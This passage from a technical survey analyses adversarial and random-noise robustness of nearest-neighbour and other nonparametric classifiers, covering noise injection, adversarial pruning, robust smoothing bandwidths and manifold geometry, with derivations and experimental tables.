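$$\omega \lesssim n^{-4/(3(d+4))}$$

This limit is higher than the phase transition, so the theorem covers a range where the perturbation already does real damage and matched training noise still doesn't help. For five dimensions and a million points, the range is about 0.05 to 0.13. The table gives the same calculation for the data sets in the paper's experiments. The figures all leave out the unknown constants, so they are only rough orders of magnitude. For the two real data sets, n is the 75% of the data left after removing the test set.

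| Data | Dimensions d | Training points n | Phase transition | Upper limit of the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, smallest | 5 | 64 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Simulation, largest | 5 | 2,048 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Abalone | 2 | 3,133 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| HTRU2 | 8 | 13,424 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Large example | 5 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

A ratio that tends to 1 is a stronger result than equal rates of convergence, because it also rules out a lasting constant-factor gain from noise injection in its window. Other changes to k-NN do bring such gains. Samworth, for example, found the best way to give closer neighbours more weight. In four dimensions this reduces the regret on clean inputs by just over 8%, the largest improvement in any dimension, without changing the rate.

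### Why matching the noise gains so little

Xing and colleagues give a brief heuristic reason for the tie. The constants in the two regrets depend on the perturbation and on the density of the stored points, and as ω shrinks, the density of the noisy points approaches that of the clean ones. A fuller explanation, which goes beyond theirs, starts from a Taylor expansion in their proof:

$$\tilde p(z) = p(z) + b(z)\,\omega^2 + O(\omega^3)$$

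There is no term in ω because the perturbation is equally likely in opposite directions. The coefficient b has two parts, one of which is the curvature of p. The other appears when the density of inputs changes in the same direction as p. A perturbed input is then more likely to have started on the denser side, so the labels there get more weight.

The wrong target is therefore off by only bω². Since p crosses ½ with nonzero slope, the boundary of the best rule also moves by an amount of order ω². A rule that keeps the old boundary picks the less likely label on a band of inputs whose width is of order ω², and within that band the probabilities of the two labels differ by only order ω². The extra error from ignoring the noise is the product of that width and that difference, which is of order ω⁴. The unavoidable increase in error is of order ω², so for small ω, matched training noise can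 remove only a tiny part of the total increase.

A one-feature example shows how far noise can move the best boundary. The positive class is three times as common as the negative one, their centres are at 1 and −1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. On clean inputs, the best boundary is at −(ln 3)/2, or about −0.549, and the error is 12.7%. The example uses Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ because it is easier to calculate with than a move of fixed length. The noise raises the variance of both classes to 1 + σ², which moves the best boundary by 0.549σ², to −0.549(1 + σ²). The figures below are original calculations from these formulas.

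| Noise level σ | Shift of the best boundary | Error, old boundary | Error, best boundary | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 12.79% | 12.79% | 0.0003 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 13.49% | 13.47% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 19.6% | 18.4% | 1.3 |

Tripling σ from 0.1 to 0.3 multiplies the gain from matching by about 3⁴, or 81, but the gain is still only 0.02 percentage points. At σ = 1, when the noise is as wide as the classes, the gain is large enough to matter. If both classes were equally common, the best boundary would stay at zero for every σ, and matching would not help.

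These figures assume that the learner knows exactly where each boundary lies. A real k-NN rule has to estimate it, and noisy stored points make that harder. Noise mixes the labels on the two sides, so p̃ crosses ½ less steeply than p does. The same chance error in the vote then displaces the boundary further. In the example, the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 + σ²). For a fixed k, and ignoring the bias, the average squared distance between the estimated boundary and the best one is roughly

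$$\frac{1}{k} + (0.549\,\sigma^2)^2 \ \text{ for clean stored points,} \qquad \frac{(1+\sigma^2)^2}{k} \ \text{ for noisy ones}$$

With σ = 0.1, injection helps only if the vote includes more than about 670 neighbours. The threshold falls to 77 with σ = 0.3 and to 10 with σ = 1. A smaller vote is so unreliable that the variance injection adds does more harm than the slight boundary error it corrects.

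The same reasoning applies in higher dimensions. The extra variance increases regret by order ω²/k, and the better target reduces it by order ω⁴. With k at its usual order of n^(4/(d+4)), the two are equal when ω is of order n^(−2/(d+4)), which is again the phase transition. So injection should do slightly worse than no injection below the transition and slightly better above it, with differences that are small compared with the total regret until ω is well past the transition. This is only a rough guide, because noisy stored points also change the bias and may allow a larger k, which could favour either method.

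It also suggests that the theorem's upper limit on ω is lower than necessary. The condition on ω³ comes from the size of the error terms in the proof. If the gain is of order ω⁴, it stays small compared with the remaining regret until ω is near n^(−1/(d+4)). For five dimensions and a million points, that would raise the limit from 0.13 to about 0.22, though nobody has proved this.

### What happened in the experiments

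Xing and colleagues simulated inputs with five independent coordinates, each drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5. The label probability was

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\,w\cdot x}}, \qquad w = (-1.5,\ -0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1.5,\ 2.5)$$

so the true boundary was a flat plane. They used between 64 and 2,048 training points and 10,000 test points, and averaged the regret over 50 repetitions. They chose k by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside a fifth of the training data and scores each candidate k on it. Because this finds the best k for only four fifths of the data, they then scaled it up by (5/4)^(4/9), or about 10%.

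As the training set grew, the regret of both rules fell at the same rate for ω up to 0.05, as the theorem predicts. But plain k-NN had lower regret for ω up to 0.5, so training on noise that exactly matched the test noise made the classifier somewhat worse.

That doesn't follow from the theorem, under which the ratio of the regrets approaches 1 in the limit. A ratio slightly above 1 at 2,048 points is compatible with this. The loss of steepness described above is one plausible cause. With at most a couple of thousand points in five dimensions, k-NN votes with few neighbours, so the extra chance error may well outweigh the benefit of the better target. But by the rough figures in the table, 0.5 lies above the phase transition even for the smallest training set, and above it injection would help by the same argument. Either the missing constants matter a good deal here or something else contributes.

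At ω = 3 the order reversed. With 64 training points, the regret was 13.8% for plain k-NN and 11.6% for the noise-injected rule (base-2 logarithms of −2.86 and −3.11), so injection removed about a sixth of it. The preprint gives this comparison for only one training-set size, but the difference of 2.2 percentage points in error is much larger than any the theory allows for small ω.

A perturbation of length 3 is very large for these data, since the inputs typically lie about 1.1 from their mean. Coordinates cannot be negative before the perturbation, but afterwards about nine in ten test inputs have at least one negative coordinate, which puts them in a region with no clean training points. Plain k-NN has to classify these inputs using training points on the nearest edge of the data, while injection spreads stored points over the region where the test inputs land. Injection also gives the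 rule the right target, which matters because p and p̃ are no longer close at this noise level. The result doesn't conflict with the theorem, which for 64 points applies only up to around 0.5.

The tests on real data were less informative. The Abalone data set covers 4,177 shellfish, and the task was to predict from length and diameter whether each was older than 10.5 years. HTRU2 has 17,898 candidate pulsar signals, with eight measurements each. Xing and colleagues normalised the measurements in both data sets and tested on a quarter of the samples, to which they added random noise. The error rates of the two rules differed little when ω was small. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't confirm the disadvantage of injection seen in the simulation.

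### "No gain" and "worse"

Xing and colleagues proved that injection brings no gain in the limit, for small ω and smooth problems, but they observed it making k-NN worse only in one simulated distribution, with small training sets. The 2020 preprint emphasises the second finding in its conclusion, which says that the better performance of plain k-NN contradicts the common belief in injecting attacks into training, and calls for more theory on when injection helps.

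The version published at AISTATS in 2021 has a more measured abstract. The preprint's abstract called the failure of noise injection a surprising "negative result". The published one says that plain k-NN can achieve "no worse predictive performance" than rules trained with injected noise, and presents this as a sign of k-NN's robustness. It also reports a new experiment, in which modern learning algorithms combined with a k-NN component inherited its robustness to random perturbation. The "no worse" claim requires ω to be small, since plain k-NN did worse in the preprint's simulation at ω = 3.

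The preprint also contradicts common belief less than its conclusion suggests. Its example of that belief is a method that trains on perturbations chosen to raise the model's loss, whereas both the injected noise and the test noise in its theorem and simulations are random. The explanation for the tie depends on that randomness, because perturbations in opposite directions cancel. This leaves an error in the target of order ω², which worsens performance by an amount of order ω⁴. An attacker's perturbations don't cancel, because they push every input towards the boundary.

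## Nearest neighbours and related rules under worst-case attack

How much harm an attacker does to k-NN depends on what the attacker knows. Papers on nearest neighbours usually write the perturbation budget as r instead of ε, and most of their theory uses the L2 norm.

### An attack computed from the true probabilities

In an appendix, Xing and colleagues analysed an attacker who knows p(x), the true probability of label 1 at x, but never looks at the trained classifier. If label 1 is more likely at x, the attacker moves x to the point within distance ω where p is lowest. Otherwise, the attacker moves x to the point within that distance where p is highest.

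Once the perturbation size ω outweighs the variance and bias of k-NN, the regret grows as ω², as it does under random perturbation, but with a constant 2d times as large, where d is the input dimension. The factor of d appears because the attacker moves inputs straight toward the boundary, while part of a random move is usually parallel to it. The factor of 2 appears because the attacker pushes inputs across the boundary from both sides, while a given random move carries them across from only one. In five dimensions, the attack therefore causes ten times as much regret as random noise of the same length.

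The regret stays at order ω² because this attacker doesn't know each input's correct label. For example, if p is 0.51 at an input near the boundary, the attack raises the error rate there only from 49% to 51%.

Robust error assumes a stronger attacker, who knows the correct label and perturbs the input only when that causes a mistake. This attacker moves the input across the boundary if the correct label is 1 and leaves it alone if the label is 0, since k-NN already gets that case wrong. The error rate at this input therefore rises from 49% to 100%. It rises by about as much at every input within reach of the boundary, so the total increase in error is proportional to the budget itself. Ignoring constants, a budget of 0.01 increases the error by 0.01 instead of 0.0001. Xing and colleagues' finding that an attack worsens only the constant therefore holds for their attack, but not for robust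 error.

The boundary of a k-NN rule has extra pieces wherever a few stored labels happen to differ from the labels around them. A white-box attacker, who can see the fitted rule, can also search for the closest of these pieces, which an attack computed from p does not take into account.

### Why a small vote is fragile

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, measured this weakness with the robustness radius, the distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. They proved that the robustness radius of 1-NN shrinks to zero as the training set grows, at any input where both labels are possible and where p and the density of inputs are continuous.

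More data makes 1-NN easier to attack in regions where labels are noisy. Suppose label 1 has a probability of 90% throughout some region, so about one in ten stored points there has label 0. On clean inputs, 1-NN still gives the correct label 82% of the time. But each point labelled 0 is surrounded by a small cell in which 1-NN returns 0, and as the data become denser, the nearest such cell gets closer to every input.

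The same happens for any fixed k. Stray labels must then form a majority among the k nearest neighbours, which is rarer. If each point has a 10% chance of label 0, this happens in 2.8% of random groups of three points and in about 1 in 30,000 groups of 15. However, the number of different neighbourhoods within the attacker's reach grows with the training set, so the attacker eventually finds one where stray labels are the majority.

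To prevent this, k has to grow with the data. Wang and colleagues showed that k-NN approaches the robustness of the Bayes classifier if k grows faster than √(dn log n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of training points, while k/n shrinks to zero. With five dimensions and a million points, √(dn log n) is about 8,300, whereas the best clean accuracy needs roughly 460 neighbours (both figures ignore constants). The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a smaller k might also be robust. In more than four dimensions, though, the condition requires a larger k than the best clean accuracy does once n is large.

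Adding random noise to the stored points doesn't solve the problem. It moves the stray points without changing their labels, so they are as common as before. It also moves points of each class into areas that previously contained only the other class. The theorem, applied to the noisy training data, implies that 1-NN becomes fragile wherever noisy copies of both classes can land, which is a wider region than the original overlap.

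### Removing the conflicting points

Wang and colleagues proposed deleting training points instead. Their experiments used a modified 1-NN that removes just enough points to keep the two classes more than 2r apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, turned this into a general method called adversarial pruning, which works as follows:

1. Choose a radius r.
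2. Link every pair of training points that have different labels and lie within 2r of each other.
3. Delete the smallest set of points that leaves no links.
4. Train k-NN, or another classifier that relies on nearby examples, on the remaining points.

A point labelled 0 among five points labelled 1 is linked to all five, so the method deletes the 0 and keeps the 1s. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm efficiently finds the smallest set of points to delete. With three or more, finding that set is NP-hard, but a fast approximation separates the classes by deleting at most twice as many points as necessary.

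Pruning has to leave points with different labels at least 2r apart because an attacker only needs to move an input halfway from one stored point to another to change its nearest neighbour. Suppose a test input is at distance τ from a remaining point with the correct label. All remaining points with the other label are then at least 2r − τ from the input. A move shorter than r − τ can't make any of them the nearest, so pruning works best where the remaining points are dense and τ is small.

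Wang and colleagues compared their modified rule with plain 1-NN and with two versions of adversarially trained 1-NN. For the first version, they attacked each training point and added the result to the training set under the original label. For the second, they added the results of several attacks. The data were 2,000 points from two interlocking half-moons, 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, and 500 abalone shells.

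Against white-box attacks, the modified rule was more accurate than all three alternatives on the half-moons and the shells at every attack size. On MNIST, it was slightly less accurate on clean images but overtook the others as the attacks grew. Wang and colleagues attributed the lower clean accuracy to having few training images relative to their dimension, so that each deletion hurts accuracy.

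### Adding attacked points to the training set

These experiments relied on attacks that can miss the smallest adversarial perturbation. One moves the input straight towards the nearest stored point with the other label. Yang and colleagues developed an exact attack. A 1-NN rule divides the space into cells, each containing the locations closest to one stored point. The cells have flat sides, so a standard optimisation routine can find the location in a given cell closest to the input. The attack does this for every cell with a different label and keeps the closest location overall.

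Because the exact attack finds the smallest successful perturbation, gradient masking can't distort the measurement. The older straight-line attack had overstated robustness. On MNIST images of 1s and 7s, reduced to 25 features, it needed an average L∞ change of 0.161 to fool plain 1-NN, while the exact attack needed only 0.070.

The table gives the average distance to the closest adversarial perturbation for plain 1-NN, then the factor by which each defence multiplied it. A factor below 1 means the defence made the classifier easier to attack. All features run from 0 to 1, and distances are in the L∞ norm. The column for Wang and colleagues refers to a later form of their rule, which also keeps every point whose label its neighbours clearly support.

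| Data | Plain 1-NN, distance | Attacked points added | Wang and colleagues' rule | Adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.151 | 0.64 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Breast cancer | 0.137 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| Forest cover | 0.066 | 0.61 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| Diabetes | 0.035 | 0.83 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 and 6 | 0.029 | 0.90 | 1.93 | 2.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 and 5 | 0.075 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
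| Fourclass | 0.090 | 0.93 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| Half-moons | 0.058 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.78 |
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 0.070 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.39 |

Adding attacked points made 1-NN less robust on eight of the nine data sets and improved its robustness by only 5% on the ninth, half-moons. It also made 3-NN less robust on eight of the nine. Pruning improved both classifiers on every data set.

Adding attacked points to the training data can make a nearest-neighbour classifier easier to attack. Suppose the classifier stores a "cat" at 0 and a "dog" at 1 on a line, so the boundary is at 0.5, and an attacker can move a point by up to 0.6. The smallest successful attacks move the cat just past 0.5 and the dog just short of 0.5. The trainer adds both attacked points with their original labels. The added dog puts the boundary closest to the original cat at about 0.25, so an attacker needs only about half as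 large a change as before.

Pruning with r = 0.6 would instead delete one of the two points, because they are less than 1.2 apart, and the classifier would then give every input the same label. It would misclassify every input from the deleted point's class, but no classifier can be robust at both points against a budget of 0.6 when they are only 1 apart. With a budget of 0.4, pruning would delete nothing, and plain 1-NN would already be robust at both points.

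The factors in the table don't reflect this loss of clean accuracy, because Yang and colleagues averaged the distances only over inputs that the classifier labelled correctly. A classifier that always returned the same label would have an infinite score. They also used r = 0.3 for every data set, which under their definition requires opposite classes to be at least 0.6 apart, although the features range from 0 to 1. The largest factors may therefore come with a substantial loss of clean accuracy.

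Adding attacked points doesn't harm every classifier of this general kind. It made single decision trees more robust on six of the nine data sets, and random forests also on six, though most of the forests' gains were under 5%. Unlike 1-NN, a decision tree need not give each added point its own region.

### The best robust classifier and how to approach it

With a large k, k-NN is as robust as the Bayes classifier, which may not be very robust. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) describes inputs spread evenly along a line, where the more likely label alternates so often that it takes both values within the attack radius r of every point. An attacker can therefore change the Bayes classifier's answer on any input, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always returns 1 is unaffected by the attack and is right half the time.

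Yang and colleagues therefore defined the r-optimal classifier, which has the highest robust accuracy for a budget of r. They construct it by choosing one region for each label, with the regions at least 2r apart, to maximize the probability that an input lies in the region for its label. The classifier then assigns each region's label to everything within r of that region. When r is zero, the required gap disappears and the result is the Bayes classifier.

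Adversarial pruning solves the same problem on the training set, since it keeps as many points as possible while maintaining the same gap. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is why pruning did slightly better than Wang and colleagues' rule, which aims for the robustness of the Bayes classifier.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that pruning followed by k-NN is r-consistent for every data distribution, as long as k shrinks to zero as a fraction of the training set as the set grows. They call a method r-consistent if, with enough data, its robust accuracy at any radius slightly below r eventually reaches at least that of the r-optimal classifier. Even k = 1 is enough, because pruning removes the stray points that make 1-NN fragile. The theorem gives no estimate of how much data this takes.

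If the classes are more than 2r apart, plain 1-NN is r-consistent without any pruning. Noise injection can't improve on this in the limit, and it does harm if the noise is too large. If the narrowest gap between the classes is 2g wide, plain 1-NN withstands any attack shorter than g. When the trainer moves each stored point by a random vector of length ω below g, each class spreads into the gap by the same amount, and the boundary stays in the middle. When ω is greater than g, points of both classes land in the middle of the gap, and an attacker needs to move an input by only about 2g − ω to reach points of the other class. With g = 0.5 and ω = 0.7, the distance an attacker needs falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

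Separation between the classes doesn't make every method robust. A histogram classifier divides the space into boxes, splits any box that holds too many points, and takes a majority vote within each. In one of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's examples, the positive class lies between 0 and 0.25 and the negative class between 0.5 and 1. No training point falls in the box from 0.25 to 0.5, so the classifier gives it the default label, negative. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can push any positive input above 0.15 into that box. Clean accuracy approaches 100%, but robust accuracy is 80%.

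In experiments on half-moons data without noise, with an L∞ budget of 0.1, the robust accuracy of 1-NN rose towards 100% as the training set grew, while that of the histogram classifier approached 50%. On noisy half-moons data, after pruning and with a budget of 0.09, robust accuracy was 80% for 1-NN and 70% for the histogram classifier.

### Smoothing on a wider scale than the attack

The alternative to deleting points is to average over more of them. A result from November 2026 shows how much averaging an attack requires. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, compare a classifier's robust error with the clean error of the Bayes classifier. Call the difference the excess robust risk, R. Let E be the ordinary excess risk (the regret on clean inputs), and let B be the probability that an input lies within r of a point the classifier labels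 differently. Then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E + B) \le R \le E + B$$

The proof treats each input separately. If the classifier gives the same label everywhere within r of the input, the attacker cannot change the prediction, so only ordinary excess risk remains. If both labels occur within r, the attacker can always cause an error. The Bayes classifier is wrong at most half the time at any input, so the excess risk in this second case is between ½ and 1.

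1-NN can be fairly accurate yet very fragile because stray points add little to E, but their cells lie close to so many inputs that B approaches 1 where the classes overlap.

Zhang and colleagues then found the best rate that any method can guarantee over a broad class of problems. They use β for the smoothness of p and α for how few inputs lie near the boundary, which reverses the letters of Xing and colleagues. Their classifier divides the space into boxes of side h, called the bandwidth, fits a polynomial to the labels in each box, and returns 1 where the fitted value is at least ½. If p is equally smooth in every direction, the best bandwidth is of the order of the larger of

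$$n^{-1/(2\beta+d)} \quad \text{and} \quad r^{1/(\beta+1)}$$

The first term is the usual bandwidth for clean accuracy, and the attack adds the second. For β = 1 and an attack budget of r = 0.01, the second term is √0.01 = 0.1, so the classifier should smooth over a distance about ten times the budget.

Consider a pocket of width h in which the less common label of the surrounding area becomes slightly more likely. With smoothness β, the probability inside the pocket can differ from ½ by about h^β. A classifier that ignores the pocket has an extra error probability of about h^β on a share h of the inputs, which adds about h^(β+1) to its total error. A classifier that labels the pocket correctly creates new boundaries, and the attacker can exploit every input within r of them, which adds error of order r. Ignoring the pocket therefore adds less error when h^(β+1) is less than r, or equivalently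 when h is less than r^(1/(β+1)). For β = 1 and r = 0.01, a robust classifier should ignore pockets narrower than about 0.1, even if they are real.

The attack affects the bandwidth only when there is enough data. In one dimension with β = 1, the usual bandwidth falls to 0.1 at about 1,000 training points. In five dimensions, this takes about ten million, and with fewer points the usual bandwidth is already wide enough. (These figures again ignore constants.)

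In the worst case, the attack adds error even for a classifier that knows p exactly. The added error is of order r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) when αβ is less than 1, and of order r when αβ is greater than 1. For β = 1, α = ½ and r = 0.01, it is about 0.03, compared with 0.001 under the attack computed from the true probabilities. If p is smoother in some directions than in others, the least smooth direction determines the added error, and extra smoothness in other directions only reduces the amount of data needed.

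The right bandwidth depends on how smooth p is, which is unknown in practice, so Zhang and colleagues try many bandwidths and choose the one with the lowest robust error on held-out data. In a simulation with 400 training points, choosing the bandwidth by clean error left far more inputs near a decision boundary, and the disadvantage grew with the budget.

They also tested the method on 569 breast tumours, using three measurements of each and averaging the error over attack budgets from 0 to 0.08. Their smoothed classifier had an average error of 6.4%, compared with 8.9% for k-NN after adversarial pruning and 9.6% for Wang and colleagues' modified 1-NN, both of which delete training points.

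Noise injection can also provide smoothing if the vote is large enough. Suppose the trainer stores many noisy copies of each training point and lets k grow with the number of copies. The vote at any location then approaches a weighted average of the original labels, with more weight on points whose noise is more likely to land there. With Gaussian noise, this is a kernel classifier with bandwidth σ. The benefit comes from the averaging, which the trainer can get more directly by raising k. A single noisy copy of each point with a small k provides almost no averaging. Under Zhang and colleagues' rate, an attack budget of 0.01 can require smoothing on a scale of 0.1, which suggests that the noise scale should not match the budget.

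### What robustness costs in accuracy

A classifier that ignores real pockets makes more mistakes on clean inputs. Zhang and colleagues calculated the trade-off for problems with β at most 1 and αβ below 1. In one dimension with β = 1, α = ½ and r = n^(−1/2), the best possible excess robust risk is of order n^(−3/8). If the classifier must also achieve the best rate for clean accuracy, the excess robust risk is of order n^(−1/3). Both risks tend to zero, but their ratio grows as n^(1/24), which is about 1.8 for a million training points.

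This is a worst case over many distributions, including ones with more and more narrow pockets as r shrinks. The effect is easier to limit for a single distribution with a simple boundary. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bounded the distance between the boundary of the best robust classifier and that of the Bayes classifier. They allowed classifiers of any shape and assumed that the difference between the two class densities grows at least in proportion to distance from the Bayes boundary. Within any bounded region, the two boundaries are then at most a constant times r apart if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and a constant times √r apart if it has corners.

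A rough calculation explains the square root. In two dimensions, cutting off the tip of a corner to a depth t shortens the boundary in proportion to t, which reduces robust error by about rt. The tip has an area of order t², and the two labels differ in probability by order t within it, so mislabelling it adds about t³ to the error. The reduction is larger than the increase until t reaches about √r. A robust classifier with a budget of r = 0.01 may therefore round off corners to a depth of around 0.1, but it moves smooth parts of the boundary by only about 0.01.

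The increase in clean error is even smaller. As with the boundary shifts caused by noise, moving a smooth boundary by r adds error of order r², or about 0.0001 for a budget of r = 0.01. Rounding off a corner in two dimensions adds about r^(3/2), or 0.001. By this estimate, a flexible classifier loses little clean accuracy when the budget is small compared with the size of the boundary's features.

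Learning such a classifier from examples is much harder. Morris and colleagues extended their bounds to finite training sets, but the number of examples required grows as r^(−Cd), where C is between 1.5 and 3. For a budget of r = 0.1 in d = 5 dimensions, this expression is about 30 million even at C = 1.5.

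## Nearest neighbours compared with adversarially trained networks

When the classes are well separated, 1-NN needs neither pruning of its training data nor a vote among more neighbours. Photographs may usually meet this condition, since few are ambiguous between, for example, a dog and a frog. Two pairs of researchers have argued that in such cases 1-NN can be more robust than an adversarially trained neural network, even though 1-NN is not trained to resist attacks.

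### Data on a thin surface

Most points in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images look like static. Researchers often assume that real photographs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, worked out what this would mean for attacks. If the surface has m dimensions and the whole space has d, the codimension, d − m, is the number of independent directions in which an input can leave the surface.

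Their attacker may take any point on the surface and move it by up to ε. A robust classifier therefore has to be correct throughout the tube of points within ε of the surface. This tube has d dimensions even if the surface has only two. Clean training points all lie on the surface, so they provide no direct information about the rest of the tube.

Adversarial training extends each label to a ball of radius ε around its training point. Suppose the training points form a square grid on a plane in d-dimensional space, just dense enough for these balls to cover the plane. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound then implies that the balls cover at most π/d of the tube, the set of points within ε of the plane. This limit is 26% in codimension 10 and 0.6% in codimension 500. More training points raise the share, but no finite number can fill the tube, because a point at height ε above the plane is within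 ε of only one point on it, the one directly below.

The share is so small because almost all of a high-dimensional tube's volume lies near its outer edge. In codimension 500, less than one part in 10²² of the volume is within 0.9ε of the plane. At that distance, the cross-section of a ball of radius ε centred on the plane has a radius of 0.44ε.

1-NN instead extends its labels straight out from the plane. For an input at height h above the plane, the squared distance to a stored point on the plane is the squared horizontal distance plus h². Since h² is the same for every such point, moving the input straight up doesn't change which of them is nearest. Each stored point's cell is therefore a column that has the same width at every height and ends only where points of another class become closer. On a curved surface, the cells also extend away from the surface if the points are dense.

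### How many training points robustness takes

Let the narrowest gap between the two classes be 2g wide, and suppose that every point on a class's surface is within a distance s of one of its training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that 1-NN is correct throughout the tube if

$$s \le 2(g - \varepsilon)$$

The proof compares an attacked input's distances to training points of the two classes. The input is within ε of its own class's surface, so it is at most ε + s from a training point with the correct label. It is at least 2g − ε from every point of the other class. The correctly labelled point is therefore nearer whenever ε + s < 2g − ε.

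For adversarial training, they analyse an idealised algorithm that succeeds perfectly within g of every training point and guarantees nothing elsewhere. The attacked input must then lie inside one of these balls, which requires ε + s ≤ g, or

$$s \le g - \varepsilon$$

The allowed distance is half as large. On a surface with m dimensions, halving s takes about 2^m times as many points.

Both conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so this alone doesn't prove that 1-NN needs less data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore worked out the exact conditions for two parallel flat surfaces that are 2 apart, so that g = 1. An attacked input at height ε is at most √(ε² + s²) from a correct training point. 1-NN needs this to be at most 2 − ε, and the ball-based algorithm needs it to be at most 1:

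$$s \le 2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon} \ \text{ for 1-NN,} \qquad s \le \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ for balls}$$

With ε = 0.5, these limits are 1.41 and 0.87. If each surface is a 20-by-20 square, a grid needs about 100 points per square for 1-NN and about 267 for the balls. In general, the balls need (2/√(1+ε))^m times as many points as 1-NN, which is never less than 2^(m/2). For ε = 0.5, this ratio is 2.7 on a plane, about 135 on a ten-dimensional surface and about 18,000 on a twenty-dimensional one.

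Adversarial training is "exponentially" less efficient in the sense that this ratio grows with the dimension of the surface, regardless of the codimension. Both numbers in the ratio are very large. If the flat surfaces had ten dimensions and the same side length, a grid for 1-NN would need about 30 trillion points on each.

The theorem is also of little use for understanding real networks, because it allows the idealised algorithm to behave arbitrarily outside the balls, whereas trained networks usually continue their pattern some way beyond their training points.

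### Circles, planes and unused coordinates

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the theory on artificial data whose codimension they could vary. One data set had two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3 and 1,000 training points on each. They embedded the circles in more and more dimensions by setting every additional coordinate to zero. They attacked ordinarily trained networks with the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, which takes several small gradient steps.

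The networks became steadily less robust as the codimension increased, but 1-NN correctly labelled nearly all of the same attacked inputs. The attacks were aimed at the networks, which would normally make the test unfair, but here the geometry also makes 1-NN robust to attacks aimed at it.

In a second experiment, they placed 225 training points on each of two parallel planes and trained networks against PGD attacks with an L2 budget of 1. Attacks with smaller budgets still succeeded, and did so more easily as the codimension rose. Even networks trained on 6,498 points were less robust than 1-NN with 450. If the grids on the two planes line up, the 1-NN boundary is exactly halfway between the planes, and no perturbation shorter than 1 can move a point on either plane across it.

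Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the directions of attacks on the circles. In codimension 1, 88% of the attacks were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with the 11% expected for random directions. In codimension 500 the share was 93%, but almost all random directions would also fall within 10 degrees, so this figure adds little evidence.

Noise injection should have opposite effects on the two classifiers in this setting. A network's weight on a coordinate that is always zero gets no gradient during ordinary training, so it keeps its random starting value unless weight decay is used. An attacker can exploit that leftover weight. Adding noise to the coordinate makes the weight affect the loss, and the ridge calculation for linear classifiers suggests that training will then push it towards zero.

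Plain 1-NN already ignores these coordinates, because moving an input along one of them adds the same amount to its squared distance from every stored point. But if the trainer moves each stored point by its own random vector of length ω, the stored points differ in these coordinates, and an attacker can move an input towards the new position of a wrong-class point.

For the two planes with aligned grids and many unused coordinates, a rough calculation puts the necessary attack length at 2/√(4 + ω²). It falls from 1 without noise to 0.89 with ω = 1 and 0.71 with ω = 2. So noise can remove a weakness from a network and add the same kind of weakness to 1-NN. (This is an original calculation, not a published result.)

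Robustness can also require a larger network. In a network built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the decision boundary consists of flat pieces. Separating circles of radius 1 and 3 takes at least three straight segments. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula gives a minimum of eight segments for robustness to L2 perturbations of up to 0.9, and 23 for perturbations of up to 0.99. Storing more points can add pieces to a 1-NN boundary.

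Their evidence on real images is weaker. They altered MNIST images to fool an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, then tested a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same images. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, the network's accuracy fell to zero, while nearest neighbours scored 78%.

The 78% shows only that attacks on the network transfer poorly to nearest neighbours. It can't be robust accuracy, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image the same grey. With ten digits to choose from, no classifier can then label more than about 11% of the images correctly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also used an attack designed for nearest neighbours, which succeeded against nearest neighbours but not against the network. Some of the resulting images began to look like the wrong digit, which suggests that the nearest-neighbour boundary is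 closer to the human one.

### Training within Voronoi cells

If balls are the problem, a trainer can search for attacks in a region of another shape. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, replaced each ball with the training point's Voronoi cell, which is the cell that 1-NN gives that point. The training objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in \mathrm{Vor}(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \right]$$

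With Voronoi cells, the trainer no longer has to choose a budget, because each cell is small where another class is close and large where it is far away. Cells of different classes also can't overlap, whereas balls can if the budget is too large, and the network is then trained to give the same input two different labels.

Checking an attacked image against every training point would be slow, so the method uses only the ten nearest points from each of the other classes. It ignores points of the same class because the attack is allowed to enter their cells. The attack takes gradient steps from the training point and stops before any step that would bring the image closer to one of the selected points than to the training point.

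On the two planes, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured accuracy averaged over all budgets up to the largest tested. In codimension 10, Voronoi training scored 0.99 and ordinary adversarial training 0.94. In codimension 500, the scores were 0.92 and 0.87. Ordinary adversarial training's 0.87 is still far higher than one might expect when the balls cover less than 1% of the tube, so the network evidently learned something that held outside the balls.

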